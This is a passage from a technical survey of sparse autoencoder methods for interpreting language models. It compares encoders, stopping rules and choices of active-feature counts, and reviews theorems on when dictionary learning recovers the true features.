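Solving for each input did not help on GPT-2 Small, an older language model from OpenAI. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on its activations, had a language model label 500 features from each, and tested how well the labels predicted where the features were active. The median score was 0.83 out of 1 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and the per-input method. They suspect they tuned the per-input method poorly. The score measures how well a label predicts a feature's activity, not whether the feature is real.

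### The available methods and their costs

An *unrolled* encoder is one of several options between a single pass and a full pursuit. It runs a fixed number of pursuit steps as layers of a network and learns some of their settings. Vompa built one called IHT-SAE, which starts from an ordinary TopK code, then repeatedly computes the residual, adjusts every strength according to its atom's inner product with the residual, and keeps the k largest strengths. Later steps can remove a feature that the first pass chose wrongly.

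*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) introduced the matching-pursuit SAE, which instead builds the code one atom at a time. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so its squared length falls by the square of the new strength. The error therefore never rises, and a user can run more or fewer steps than in training, while TopK SAEs often get worse when the number of active features changes.

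In matching pursuit, unlike in orthogonal matching pursuit, the residual need not stay perpendicular to the atoms chosen earlier. Costa and colleagues designed the matching-pursuit SAE for hierarchies in which features at different levels are perpendicular but features at the same level may overlap. On a synthetic tree of this kind, it was the only SAE they tested whose dictionary preserved both the perpendicularity between levels and the overlap within them. The choice of encoder can therefore affect which atoms the SAE learns, as well as how it uses them.

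Vompa compared these encoders on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with at most 32 active features. The added loss is how much the model's prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, variance explained | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
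| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

Sixteen IHT steps take as much arithmetic as 32 steps of matching pursuit. On CLIP, every multi-step encoder clearly beat a single pass. On Qwen3-4B, 16 IHT steps did more damage than a single pass, while matching pursuit did less than half as much. Vompa attributes this to the few very large strengths in language model activations, which matching pursuit can subtract before they distort the smaller ones.

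A researcher who already has a trained SAE can also freeze its decoder and replace only the encoder. One choice is FISTA, an algorithm for the LASSO that uses momentum from earlier iterations to converge faster. Each iteration computes the residual, moves all strengths a little in the direction that reduces the error, shrinks them towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero. Atoms can enter and leave the support, and the starting point doesn't affect the final error and penalty, because the LASSO objective is convex. The user has to choose the penalty weight λ, and FISTA tends to make strengths too small because it solves the LASSO.

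The other common choice is OMP. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith ran OMP on frozen expander decoders and found that it cut reconstruction error by 15 to 25% in every configuration. Most of the reduction came from choosing different atoms. For the sparsest decoder, picking all 64 atoms at once and refitting their strengths kept about 82% of the atoms the encoder had chosen and lowered the error from 0.570 to 0.546. The error fell to 0.458 when the atoms were chosen one at a time.

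| Method | Points in its favour | Points against it | Cost, where one SAE pass is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | Fast enough for millions of tokens per second | Cannot recover all codes exactly | 1 |
| Unrolled encoder, 4 to 16 steps | Can correct early mistakes | Extra steps sometimes hurt | about 5 to 17 in arithmetic |
| Matching-pursuit SAE, 32 steps | Lowest added loss on both of Vompa's models | Never refits earlier strengths | about 17 in arithmetic |
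| FISTA on a frozen decoder | Reaches the best LASSO solution for that decoder | Shrinks strengths and needs a choice of λ | about 100 to 300 in arithmetic |
| OMP on a frozen decoder | Cuts error by 15 to 25% | Never removes an atom | 13,500 to 21,400 in running time, in plain form |

OMP is slow mainly because its steps must run one after another. On the sparsest expander decoder, Mendoza-Smith's fastest version took 135 times as long as the encoder. Adding four atoms per step reduced that to 33 times, with almost the same error. These shortcuts rely on atoms with few nonzero entries. On an ordinary dense decoder, the best version took about 11,000 times as long as the encoder. OMP is therefore too slow to process a whole training corpus, but at 207 tokens per second it can check 10,000 activations in under a minute.

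### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

Even a better inference method can use only the atoms in its dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether a poor encoder or a poor dictionary does more damage when an SAE has to learn both. They generated synthetic activations from a random dictionary, giving each active feature a strength between 0 and 1. Because they knew the true atoms, they could run FISTA with them as an *oracle*, which measures how much of the code a per-input method recovers with a perfect dictionary. They also tested DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary by alternating between solving for the codes and adjusting the atoms.

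The test data contained combinations of features that never occurred in training. One chosen feature was active only alongside features from the first half of the feature list during training, and only alongside features from the second half in the test. An encoder that has learned to recognise the chosen feature partly by the features that usually accompany it will fail this test. FISTA uses only the activation and the dictionary, so if the dictionary contains the true atoms, new combinations are no harder for it than familiar ones.

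With 50 to 200 features and 3 to 10 of them active, the oracle showed the phase transition that compressed sensing predicts. Its correlation with the true codes rose sharply to nearly 1 once d passed the threshold. DL-FISTA followed the same curve but needed somewhat more dimensions. The SAEs also improved as d grew, but levelled off at a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5, even with more than enough dimensions.

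More training data did not bring the SAEs up to DL-FISTA's score. With 100 features, 10 active and 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at roughly 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000. The JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, fell from 0.45 to below 0.1 as the training data increased.

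A stronger encoder did not help with new combinations either. In a small example with three features in a plane, an SAE was trained on activations that combined features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder made its codes nearly perfect on the training pairs, but the SAE still described every activation from the new pair with a combination from training. This is worrying for anyone who uses SAEs to study unusual behaviour, where new combinations are most likely.

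To test whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze each SAE's decoder and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The scores hardly changed, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. Starting FISTA from the encoder's code made no difference once it had converged. The penalty in these runs was 1,000 times larger than in SAE training, so they also tried a wide range of other penalties. With 5,000 features, the best penalty raised the score of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, but the oracle reached about 0.95. They concluded that the dictionary was the main problem because its atoms pointed in the wrong directions, although their lengths were right.

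The TopK SAE with 100 features is an exception. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on this dictionary scored about 0.87, far above the TopK encoder's scores at that size. Only about half of the features the encoder reported were truly active, so the encoder was a larger problem than the dictionary. The paper is inconsistent about whether TopK dictionaries stay this accurate at larger sizes. The text gives a similarity of 0.2 to 0.35 at 5,000 features, while a figure caption gives one above 0.9 at every size.

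The encoders also chose very poor supports at 5,000 features. When 10 features were active, the ReLU SAE reported about 120, and roughly one of those was correct. TopK reported 10, and on most inputs none were correct. No encoder can score well on support recovery if the atoms point in the wrong directions, yet Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat this as a measure of the encoder alone.

DL-FISTA's atoms were also far off at 5,000 features, and at 10,000 its score fell to about 0.3, while the oracle stayed at 0.95 or above. Unlike the SAEs, DL-FISTA did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations. The oracle's success shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the codes, but neither way of learning a dictionary could use that information.

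### Results on real language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested DL-FISTA with 2,048 atoms on Pythia-70M and 16,384 on Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows the true features of these models, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on each method's codes and measured its accuracy on eight text classification tasks.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
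| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. Its lead over the raw activations was under 0.2 points on both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, and results on Pythia-70M vary by about that much between runs.

These results show that per-input inference is practical with 16,384 atoms, but they are weak evidence that it finds the right features. The classifier does almost as well with no dictionary. In the synthetic experiments, a linear probe still separated the two classes well with 10,000 features (a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance), although its correlation with the true codes dropped to 0.07. The real tasks also don't test new combinations, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text.

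### Comparing supports on the same decoder

Researchers can apply the encoder swap to any trained SAE, even when they don't know the true codes:

1. Subtract the decoder's offset c from the activation.
2. Run OMP on the frozen dictionary until it has chosen as many atoms as the encoder did. If the encoder allows only positive strengths, restrict OMP in the same way.
3. Count the features that appear in both supports, and note the strengths of those that appear in only one.

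If the supports differ, at least one is wrong, since an activation has only one true support. The comparison does not show which one, and OMP's support should not be assumed correct. In the retraining experiments by Nelson and colleagues, OMP's codes were less reproducible than the encoder's on Pythia-160M for all four SAE variants. A difference limited to weak features matters less than one that includes the strongest feature in the explanation.

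Simulated activations can help decide which method to trust. One can make them by multiplying the SAE's codes by D and adding random noise about as large as the SAE's usual reconstruction error. The true support of each simulated activation is known, so one can count how often each method recovers it. This tests both methods on realistic combinations of features, although the errors on real activations are probably less random than the added noise.

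If the supports agree, the encoder is less likely to be the source of error, but agreement doesn't test the dictionary. Both methods choose from the same atoms, so if a true feature has no atom, both miss it and may select the same spurious neighbours instead. In the swap experiments, the encoder and FISTA scored about equally badly on a bad dictionary. Two methods can also make the same mistake with a correct dictionary, as OMP and basis pursuit did on e₁ + e₂ in the five-atom example.

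Reconstruction error is a poor way to choose between two codes that disagree. OMP will usually have the lower error because it selects atoms to reduce the error, whether or not they correspond to real features. For example, if the activation is pure noise and the dictionary has 4,096 random atoms in 512 dimensions, the 64 atoms with the largest inner products explain about half of the activation's energy once their strengths are refitted, and OMP typically explains more. The error is also an unreliable measure of how well a code preserves what the model uses. In Vompa's results for Qwen3-4B, all the encoders explained between 99.88% and 99.90% of the variance, but the worst added three times as much loss as the best.

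## Deciding how many features to report

Every inference method needs a rule for when to stop adding features. Stopping too early leaves out features that are present, and stopping too late adds ones that are absent. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reproduced this trade-off on large synthetic datasets with known features. The balance between the two errors depended on the SAE's L0, its average number of active features.

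### Five ways to stop

| Rule | Stop when | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | the code has k features | how many features are active |
| Residual norm | ‖r‖ is at most b | the total length of the noise |
| Largest correlation | no atom's inner product with r exceeds τ | the noise along a single direction |
| Penalty weight | another feature would add more penalty than it saves in error | a suitable λ |
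| Held-out error | the error on withheld entries of x stops falling | that noise in different entries is unrelated |

Lu lists the first three as stopping rules for OMP. If the best remaining atom has an inner product c with the residual, adding it lowers the squared error by at least c². The correlation rule is therefore based on what the next atom would contribute, whereas the residual rule uses only the total size of the residual.

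The penalty weight sets a similar threshold. After the LASSO minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, no atom has an inner product above λ/2 with the residual. If the atoms are perpendicular, the LASSO also shrinks every strength by λ/2 and removes features weaker than that.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that the sparsity penalty removes nearly all of a component that a network spreads over many weak features, even when the dictionary is perfect. For example, suppose one feature has strength 1 and a second component of the same total length is spread randomly over 100 perpendicular atoms. With λ = 0.6, the single feature keeps a strength of 0.7, but by their bound the code retains less than 0.3% of the second component's energy.

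To choose k by held-out error, one has to withhold some of the d entries of an activation, fit the code to the others and predict the missing ones. An atom that only fits noise should then make the prediction worse. Withholding whole activations doesn't help, because the encoder takes each test activation as input, so more features usually lower the reconstruction error.

### The smallest strength that OMP can safely detect

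Cai and Wang (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Signal Recovery With Noise*, proved how strong features must be for the residual rule to work. Suppose that μ < 1/(2k − 1), that the noise has length at most b, and that OMP stops as soon as the residual has length at most b. Then OMP returns exactly the true support if every active feature has a strength of at least

2b / (1 − (2k − 1)μ).

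With a coherence of 0.05, five active features and noise of length 0.1, the smallest safe strength is 0.2/0.55, or about 0.36.

The proof splits the residual into a part from true features not yet chosen and a part from noise. Since atoms have unit length, noise changes any inner product by at most b. In the worst case, it lowers the best true atom's inner product by b and raises a wrong atom's by b, which is why the formula contains 2b. The denominator accounts for overlap between atoms. As long as a true feature is missing, the signal left in the residual is longer than 2b, so the residual is longer than b and OMP continues. OMP stops once it has chosen all k true atoms, because only noise remains.

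If some features are weaker than the safe strength, exact recovery is not guaranteed, but Cai and Wang prove two partial results. The table gives these and the exact recovery guarantee for the same example.

| Stop when the residual is at most | Guarantee | Strength required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The support is exact | 0.36, for every active feature |
| 0.1 | OMP picks only true atoms until it has all the strong ones, but may then add false ones | 0.81, to count as strong |
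| 1.08 | OMP picks no false atoms and finds all the strong ones | 1.47, to count as strong |

If weak features may be present, the user can rule out spurious features only by stopping at a residual more than ten times the noise level. The explanation may then omit features with strengths up to 1.47.

The condition on μ is the same coherence condition that current SAEs cannot meet. Cai and Wang also state the theorem with the exact recovery condition. If M is the largest total in that condition and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the active atoms, the safe strength is 2b/((1 − M)λ_min). A researcher can compute this for a reported support, but the result holds only if that support is the true one. *A Sharp Condition for Exact Support Recovery With Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) uses restricted isometry instead and requires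 both δ_{k+1} < 1/√(k + 1) and a minimum strength. For 40 features the limit on δ_{k+1} is 0.156, which random atoms in 768 dimensions do not meet.

Random noise allows a much better threshold than worst-case noise. Suppose each entry of e is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The inner product of e with any one atom then also has standard deviation σ, but OMP looks at the largest of n such values. A standard bound for that maximum is

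σ√(2 ln n),

or about 4.1σ for 4,096 atoms and 4.7σ for 65,536. Below this level, the best-matching atom may be matching nothing but noise. The bound isn't strict. With 4,096 random atoms, about one pure-noise activation in six would have an atom above 4.1σ, so a safer threshold is √2 times as high, about 5.8σ.

For d = 768 and n = 4,096, Cai and Wang's theorems require strengths of about 60σ with the residual rule and 11.5σ with the correlation rule at the safer threshold, before dividing by 1 − (2k − 1)μ. The correlation rule can guarantee the detection of features about five times weaker because an inner product picks up only the noise along one atom, while the residual contains noise from all 768 dimensions.

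### When nobody knows the noise level

An engineer can measure a sensor's noise by switching off the signal. This isn't possible with a network's activations, so researchers usually use the SAE's reconstruction error as b instead. In the retraining experiments by Nelson and colleagues, the best SAE on Pythia-160M left an error of about 38% of the activation's length. With that b, Cai and Wang's theorem would require a feature's strength to be at least 76% of the activation's length, even if the atoms are perpendicular. Unless the noise cancels part of the signal, at most one perpendicular feature in an activation can be that strong.

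The Gaussian threshold is more useful as a rough guide. If that 38% error were random and evenly spread over 768 entries, 4.1σ would be about 5.6% of the activation's length. Forty perpendicular features of equal strength would each be about 15% of that length, well above the threshold. Features weaker than about two fifths of that strength could be noise.

This calculation is optimistic because the error contains features that the dictionary never learned as well as random noise. Suppose an unlearned feature is active with strength 1 and overlaps by 0.5 with some atom. The atom then has an inner product of 0.5 with the residual, far above any threshold set for random noise, so the correlation rule adds the atom as a spurious feature. Held-out entries don't solve the problem, because the unlearned feature contributes to those entries too and the spurious atom does help to predict them.

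A looser residual rule can stop too early. In the five-atom example, if OMP stops once the unexplained energy is below 5%, it selects a single incorrect atom.

### Inputs that need more or fewer features

A fixed count avoids the noise problem but assumes that every input has the same number of active features. An SAE that always reports 40 features will report at least 30 spurious ones for a token with only 10 active features, and will miss at least 60 for a token with 100. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identified the fixed count as a key drawback of TopK.

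BatchTopK, which appeared at about the same time, keeps the largest encoder outputs across a whole batch of activations, so an input with many strong features can keep more of them. After training, it instead applies one threshold to all inputs and atoms.

Two later designs choose k for each input directly. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trains a linear probe to estimate a text's complexity from its activation, then converts the estimate into k. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the value of k together with the rest of the SAE, using a smooth version of the TopK selection that allows training by gradient descent.

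A varying k is more plausible than a fixed one, but the variation isn't evidence that k is right. A complex text doesn't necessarily activate more features at every token, and a learned k depends on the training objective.

### Features near the cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied the features that only just make it into a TopK code. They trained SAEs on GPT-2, had a language model paraphrase short texts, and measured how often a feature active on the original was still active on the paraphrase. They call this the feature's *sensitivity*.

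To separate the effects of k and dictionary size, they trained SAEs with every combination of three values of k and three dictionary sizes. For rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Quadrupling the dictionary size hardly changed sensitivity. In the largest dictionary, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose, so a researcher who looked only at the error would have chosen the least reliable SAE.

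Selected features closer to the cutoff were more likely to drop out when the text was paraphrased. Of the eighth closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the eighth farthest from it. In one case, the feature in the last of the 128 places fell to 155th when "transcends language" became "surpasses language barriers".

The 94.1% probably overstates the problem. At k = 128, the lowest-ranked selected features often have negative encoder outputs, which the ReLU sets to zero, so these features were never active. The eight groups together contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 paraphrase pairs, which suggests that they include these inactive features. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations of all tokens in a text before applying the SAE, which may leave weak traces of many features near the cutoff. They avoided the first problem in a second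 test, on a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B, by counting only features that were active on the original text. The dropout rate still fell from 61.8% nearest the threshold to 1.5% farthest from it.

They also tried to repair the SAE by training it to rank the features active on the original text above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss in reconstruction. In Gemma-2-9B, sensitivity fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage points. Much of the gain in GPT-2 may not reflect better detection of shared meaning. In a related measurement, the share of rare features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose by 6.5 points, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, by 5.5 points.

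Each feature's distance from the cutoff is worth reporting next to its strength, since it takes almost no computation. When a feature is close to the cutoff, the side it falls on is only weak evidence of whether the property is present.

However, a feature far above the cutoff can still have the wrong label. Ma and colleagues took the texts that most strongly activated supposed reasoning features and had a language model reword them while preserving the reasoning. Some of the paraphrases no longer activated the features. Since these features had been far above any cutoff, they more likely responded to the wording than to the reasoning.

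### How a low count corrupts the dictionary

With a fixed dictionary, a bad stopping rule affects only the codes. During training it also affects the atoms, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) demonstrated in *Sparse but Wrong*. They generated activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at a time and random correlations between them. The true dictionary has a coherence of zero, so it passes every certificate in compressed sensing. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with three values of L0.

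| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every atom mixed several features, and those for common features were the worst |
| 11 | All the true features |
| 18 | Many correct atoms and some mixtures |

To find out why, they built an SAE with the correct dictionary and limited it to five active features. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that had learned the wrong dictionary. Training therefore rewards the wrong dictionary when L0 is too low. The usual comparison of SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0 would also rank the correct dictionary below the wrong one.

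An example with two perpendicular features of strength 1 shows the cause. Feature 1 is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. The SAE is limited to one atom per input. With the correct atoms, it loses one feature whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the first atom towards feature 2, with weights of 0.6 on feature 1 and 0.4 on feature 2, lowers the average to 0.154. The SAE can reach zero error by pointing one atom at feature 1 and the other midway between the two features, but then no atom points at feature 2.

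Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that this pressure exists for any number of perpendicular features if some inputs have more active features than the SAE may report. If atom i is in the code while feature j is active but left out, tilting atom i towards feature j by a small amount ε reduces the error on such inputs in proportion to ε, but increases the error on other inputs only in proportion to ε². The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it.

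They confirmed this with five features, two active on average, by starting an SAE from the correct dictionary and setting L0 to 1.8. The atoms for four of the features absorbed a positive amount of the fifth when it tended to occur with them, and a negative amount when it tended to occur without them. When the features were uncorrelated, the atoms did not mix. An atom for French poetry could therefore contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature, and using it to steer a model would also push the model away from Harry Potter.

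The proof doesn't fully explain these signs. It covers SAEs without offsets and predicts positive mixing for any two features that sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. The trained SAEs had offsets, which can account for the average contribution of omitted features, so the mixing in their atoms probably reflects only the correlations.

The damage from a low L0 can also be permanent. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 during training still learned the correct features, but SAEs that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many incorrect atoms. Lowering L0 to the target during training is therefore safer than raising it.

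### Choosing L0 from the atoms

In a real network, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the atoms overlap, because atoms that have absorbed the same feature point in more similar directions. Their measure, c_dec, is the average absolute inner product over all pairs of atoms. They train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the lowest c_dec. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to the true value when they put the features in only 40 dimensions, which forced the features to overlap.

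JumpReLU SAEs came close to the right number of features without this search. Their L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, probably because each atom learns its own threshold.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, simple classifiers that used only a few SAE features also did best when L0 was near 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, so if these results carry over, the atoms in those SAEs are likely to be mixtures.

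The measure is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200. At another, its minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some atoms seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, which would happen if one threshold were too low for some features and too high for others. A method for adjusting L0 automatically worked well on the synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

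Low overlap is an imperfect sign that the atoms are correct, because the correct atoms for related features may point in similar directions. The measure would also be much less useful for an SAE trained with an overlap penalty like that of Miller and colleagues, because the penalty lowers c_dec directly.

The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 atoms for the 50 features, c_dec was lowest near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. The figure of 200 for Gemma-2-2B therefore applies to SAEs with 32,768 atoms, and the network could have more than 200 features active.

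The advice to raise L0 and Huang and colleagues' finding that a larger k makes rare features less reliable may both be right, because the two groups seem to have studied SAEs on opposite sides of a limit on the number of active features. The rule of thumb d ≥ 2k·ln(n/k) allows about 230 active features for the Gemma-2-2B SAEs, and the public ones with fewer than 100 are well below that. For GPT-2 with 12,288 atoms, it allows about 75, and the least reliable SAEs reported had up to 128. The rule assumes a random dictionary, so the match could be a coincidence, but it gives a reasonable upper end for a search over L0.

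## Checking whether training found the right dictionary

The guarantees for codes all take D as given. If an atom has the wrong direction, basis pursuit can still return the sparsest code exactly, but that code describes the activation in terms of an incorrect dictionary.

Learning D is harder than finding z for a fixed D, because both factors of Dz are unknown. The LASSO is convex when D is fixed, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. Learning D as well makes the problem nonconvex, and reordering the atoms of any solution gives another that fits equally well. A researcher therefore needs to know whether only one dictionary fits the data, apart from order and scale, and whether training finds it. The second question is pressing because Barin-Pacela and colleagues swapped encoders on frozen decoders and found that the learned dictionaries caused most of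 the damage.

### When the data admit only one dictionary

The easy case is k = 1, where each activation contains only one feature. Suppose each of the n features appears at least once. Any dictionary that codes each of these activations with a single atom must contain a multiple of every true atom. Two features cannot share an atom, because their directions are not parallel. So n activations, one per feature, are enough to determine the true atoms up to scale.

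For larger k, features need never appear alone, and the proof isolates each atom by intersecting the subspaces of supports that share it. Nelson and colleagues adapted this argument to SAEs, but it is much older. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein used the same idea in 2006, under conditions that Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, list as follows:

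- The true dictionary and the learned one both have spark above 2k.
- Every code, true or learned, has exactly k active features.
- Every possible support occurs at least k + 1 times.
- Any k + 1 codes with the same support span k dimensions, and any k + 1 with different supports span k + 1.

The conditions on the learned dictionary are hard to check because nobody can compute the spark of a large dictionary. Hillar and Sommer showed that these conditions are unnecessary. If the true dictionary has spark above 2k and the data are rich enough, any method that reconstructs every activation exactly with k-sparse codes has found the true dictionary and the true codes.

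SAE training sets, at roughly 10⁹ activations, are far too small to be "rich enough" for Hillar and Sommer's results to apply. With 4,096 atoms taken 40 at a time, there are about 10⁹⁶ possible supports. If the strengths are random, their result requires k + 1 activations per support, or about 10⁹⁸ in total. Their construction of a single set of codes that works for every dictionary with the required spark takes about 10¹⁹⁵.

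### How later results reduce the data needed

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that a small collection of supports is enough, provided that the supports containing any given atom have no other atom in common and that every atom belongs to the same number of supports, r. For example, suppose 4,096 atoms are arranged in a 64 × 64 grid, and each row and each column is a support with 64 active features. Each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column, so these 128 supports suffice. For k = 40, one can arrange the atoms in a ring and use every run of 40 consecutive atoms, which gives 4,096 supports.

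The theorem also allows for noise. If the learned dictionary reconstructs the data closely enough, the error in each recovered atom is at most a constant times the reconstruction error.

However, the number of activations required per support is still enormous. A rival dictionary might use a different support for every activation, but the proof requires k activations for which the rival uses the same support. To guarantee this, the number of activations on each true support must exceed (k − 1) times the number of supports the rival has. For the ring, that is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ activations. This is a worst-case count, but in simulations with small collections of supports, the chance of success approached one with a small fraction of that number.

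The theorem also allows the true dictionary to have spark of 2k or less, which matters for SAEs, provided that no two supports in the data together contain a linearly dependent set of atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar give the example of six atoms, e₁ to e₅ and e₁ + e₃ + e₅, with two active at a time. The atoms e₁, e₃, e₅ and e₁ + e₃ + e₅ are linearly dependent, so some two-feature codes are not unique if any pair can be active. If only neighbours in the cyclic order are active together, no two supports together contain all four of these atoms, and the data still determine the dictionary.

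Second, the learned dictionary may be too large, but for each surplus atom, up to r − 1 true ones can be missing. In the grid, r is 2, so an SAE with 5,000 atoms is guaranteed to contain at least 3,192 of the 4,096 true ones. In the ring, r is 40, so an SAE with 105 surplus atoms is guaranteed to contain only one true atom. Since nobody knows how many features a language model has, a researcher cannot expect to guess n this closely.

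Much less data is needed if the codes are random. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved that on the order of n ln n activations are enough to determine a square dictionary, which has n atoms in n dimensions. For n = 4,096, that is about 34,000 times a constant. They also gave an algorithm that finds the dictionary in polynomial time when the codes are sparse enough. But a square dictionary has no superposition, and superposition is the reason for using an SAE.

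### Whether training can reach the right dictionary

Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, studied a setting closer to practice. They treated the LASSO loss, minimised over the codes and averaged over the training data, as a function of D. They proved that, with high probability, this loss has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even when the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions and the data include noise and some outliers that do not follow the model.

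One condition is μ₁(k) ≤ 1/4, where μ₁ is the Babel function. By the Welch bound, this allows at most 7 active features when d = 768 and n = 4,096. The number of activations has to grow like d·n³, which is about 5 × 10¹³ here if the constant is 1.

The table compares these results for n = 4,096 and k = 40. The counts come from substituting into the published formulas.

| Result | Main requirements | Sufficient activations |
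|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | Every support occurs, and both dictionaries have spark above 2k | 10⁹⁸ |
| Hillar and Sommer | Every support occurs with random strengths, and the true dictionary has spark above 2k | 10⁹⁸ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | 4,096 well-chosen supports and small errors | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Spielman and colleagues | Random codes, no noise and n = d | 34,000 times a constant |
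| Gribonval and colleagues | Random codes and low coherence, which rules out k = 40 at d = 768 | 5 × 10¹³ times a constant |

Some algorithms are proven to recover overcomplete dictionaries from realistic amounts of data. Gribonval and colleagues list one by Agarwal and co-workers that needs on the order of n² ln n activations, about 140 million here. But with its constants set to 1, the proof covers only noiseless activations with about two active features each.

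Even if there is a local minimum near the true dictionary, training starts from random atoms and may settle in a different minimum far away. The theorem also assumes that each code is the exact LASSO solution, whereas an SAE uses the output of its one-pass encoder.

### Sparse autoencoders when features appear alone

Recent theorems deal with SAEs directly. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed an SAE that has no offsets or sparsity penalty and whose encoder reuses the decoder's weights. They assumed that the features are independent and equally likely to be active. If the true atoms that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction loss, but the codes can still be wrong.

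In one of their examples, the atoms are e₁, e₂ and −e₂, with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two nearly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature is now ranked second, and the second strongest is missing.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where each feature is almost never active. In that limit, the true dictionary is optimal if no two atoms have a positive inner product, and it is the only optimum if the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet the inner-product condition. The limit in 768 dimensions is therefore 1,536 features, so the theorem cannot cover 4,096.

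The sparsity condition is also strong, because the proof relies on activations that contain at most one feature. With 40 of 4,096 features active on average, each feature is absent 99% of the time, yet if features fire independently, the chance of an activation with at most one is only about 10⁻¹⁶. The theorem is therefore close to the easy case, k = 1.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) works in the same limit but covers many SAE designs. It approximates the loss by summing the errors in reconstructing each feature when that feature appears alone. The approximate loss is zero exactly when all these reconstructions are perfect, and an SAE with more atoms than features can achieve this without having learned any of the features.

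For example, an SAE can have the atoms (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with a ReLU encoder that uses the same weights, when the true features are two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂. It reconstructs every non-negative combination of the two features exactly, although no atom points along either feature. To represent e₁, this SAE needs two atoms with a total strength of 1.41, while the true dictionary needs one with strength 1. A sparsity penalty would therefore favour the true dictionary, but the theory's approximate loss leaves that penalty out.

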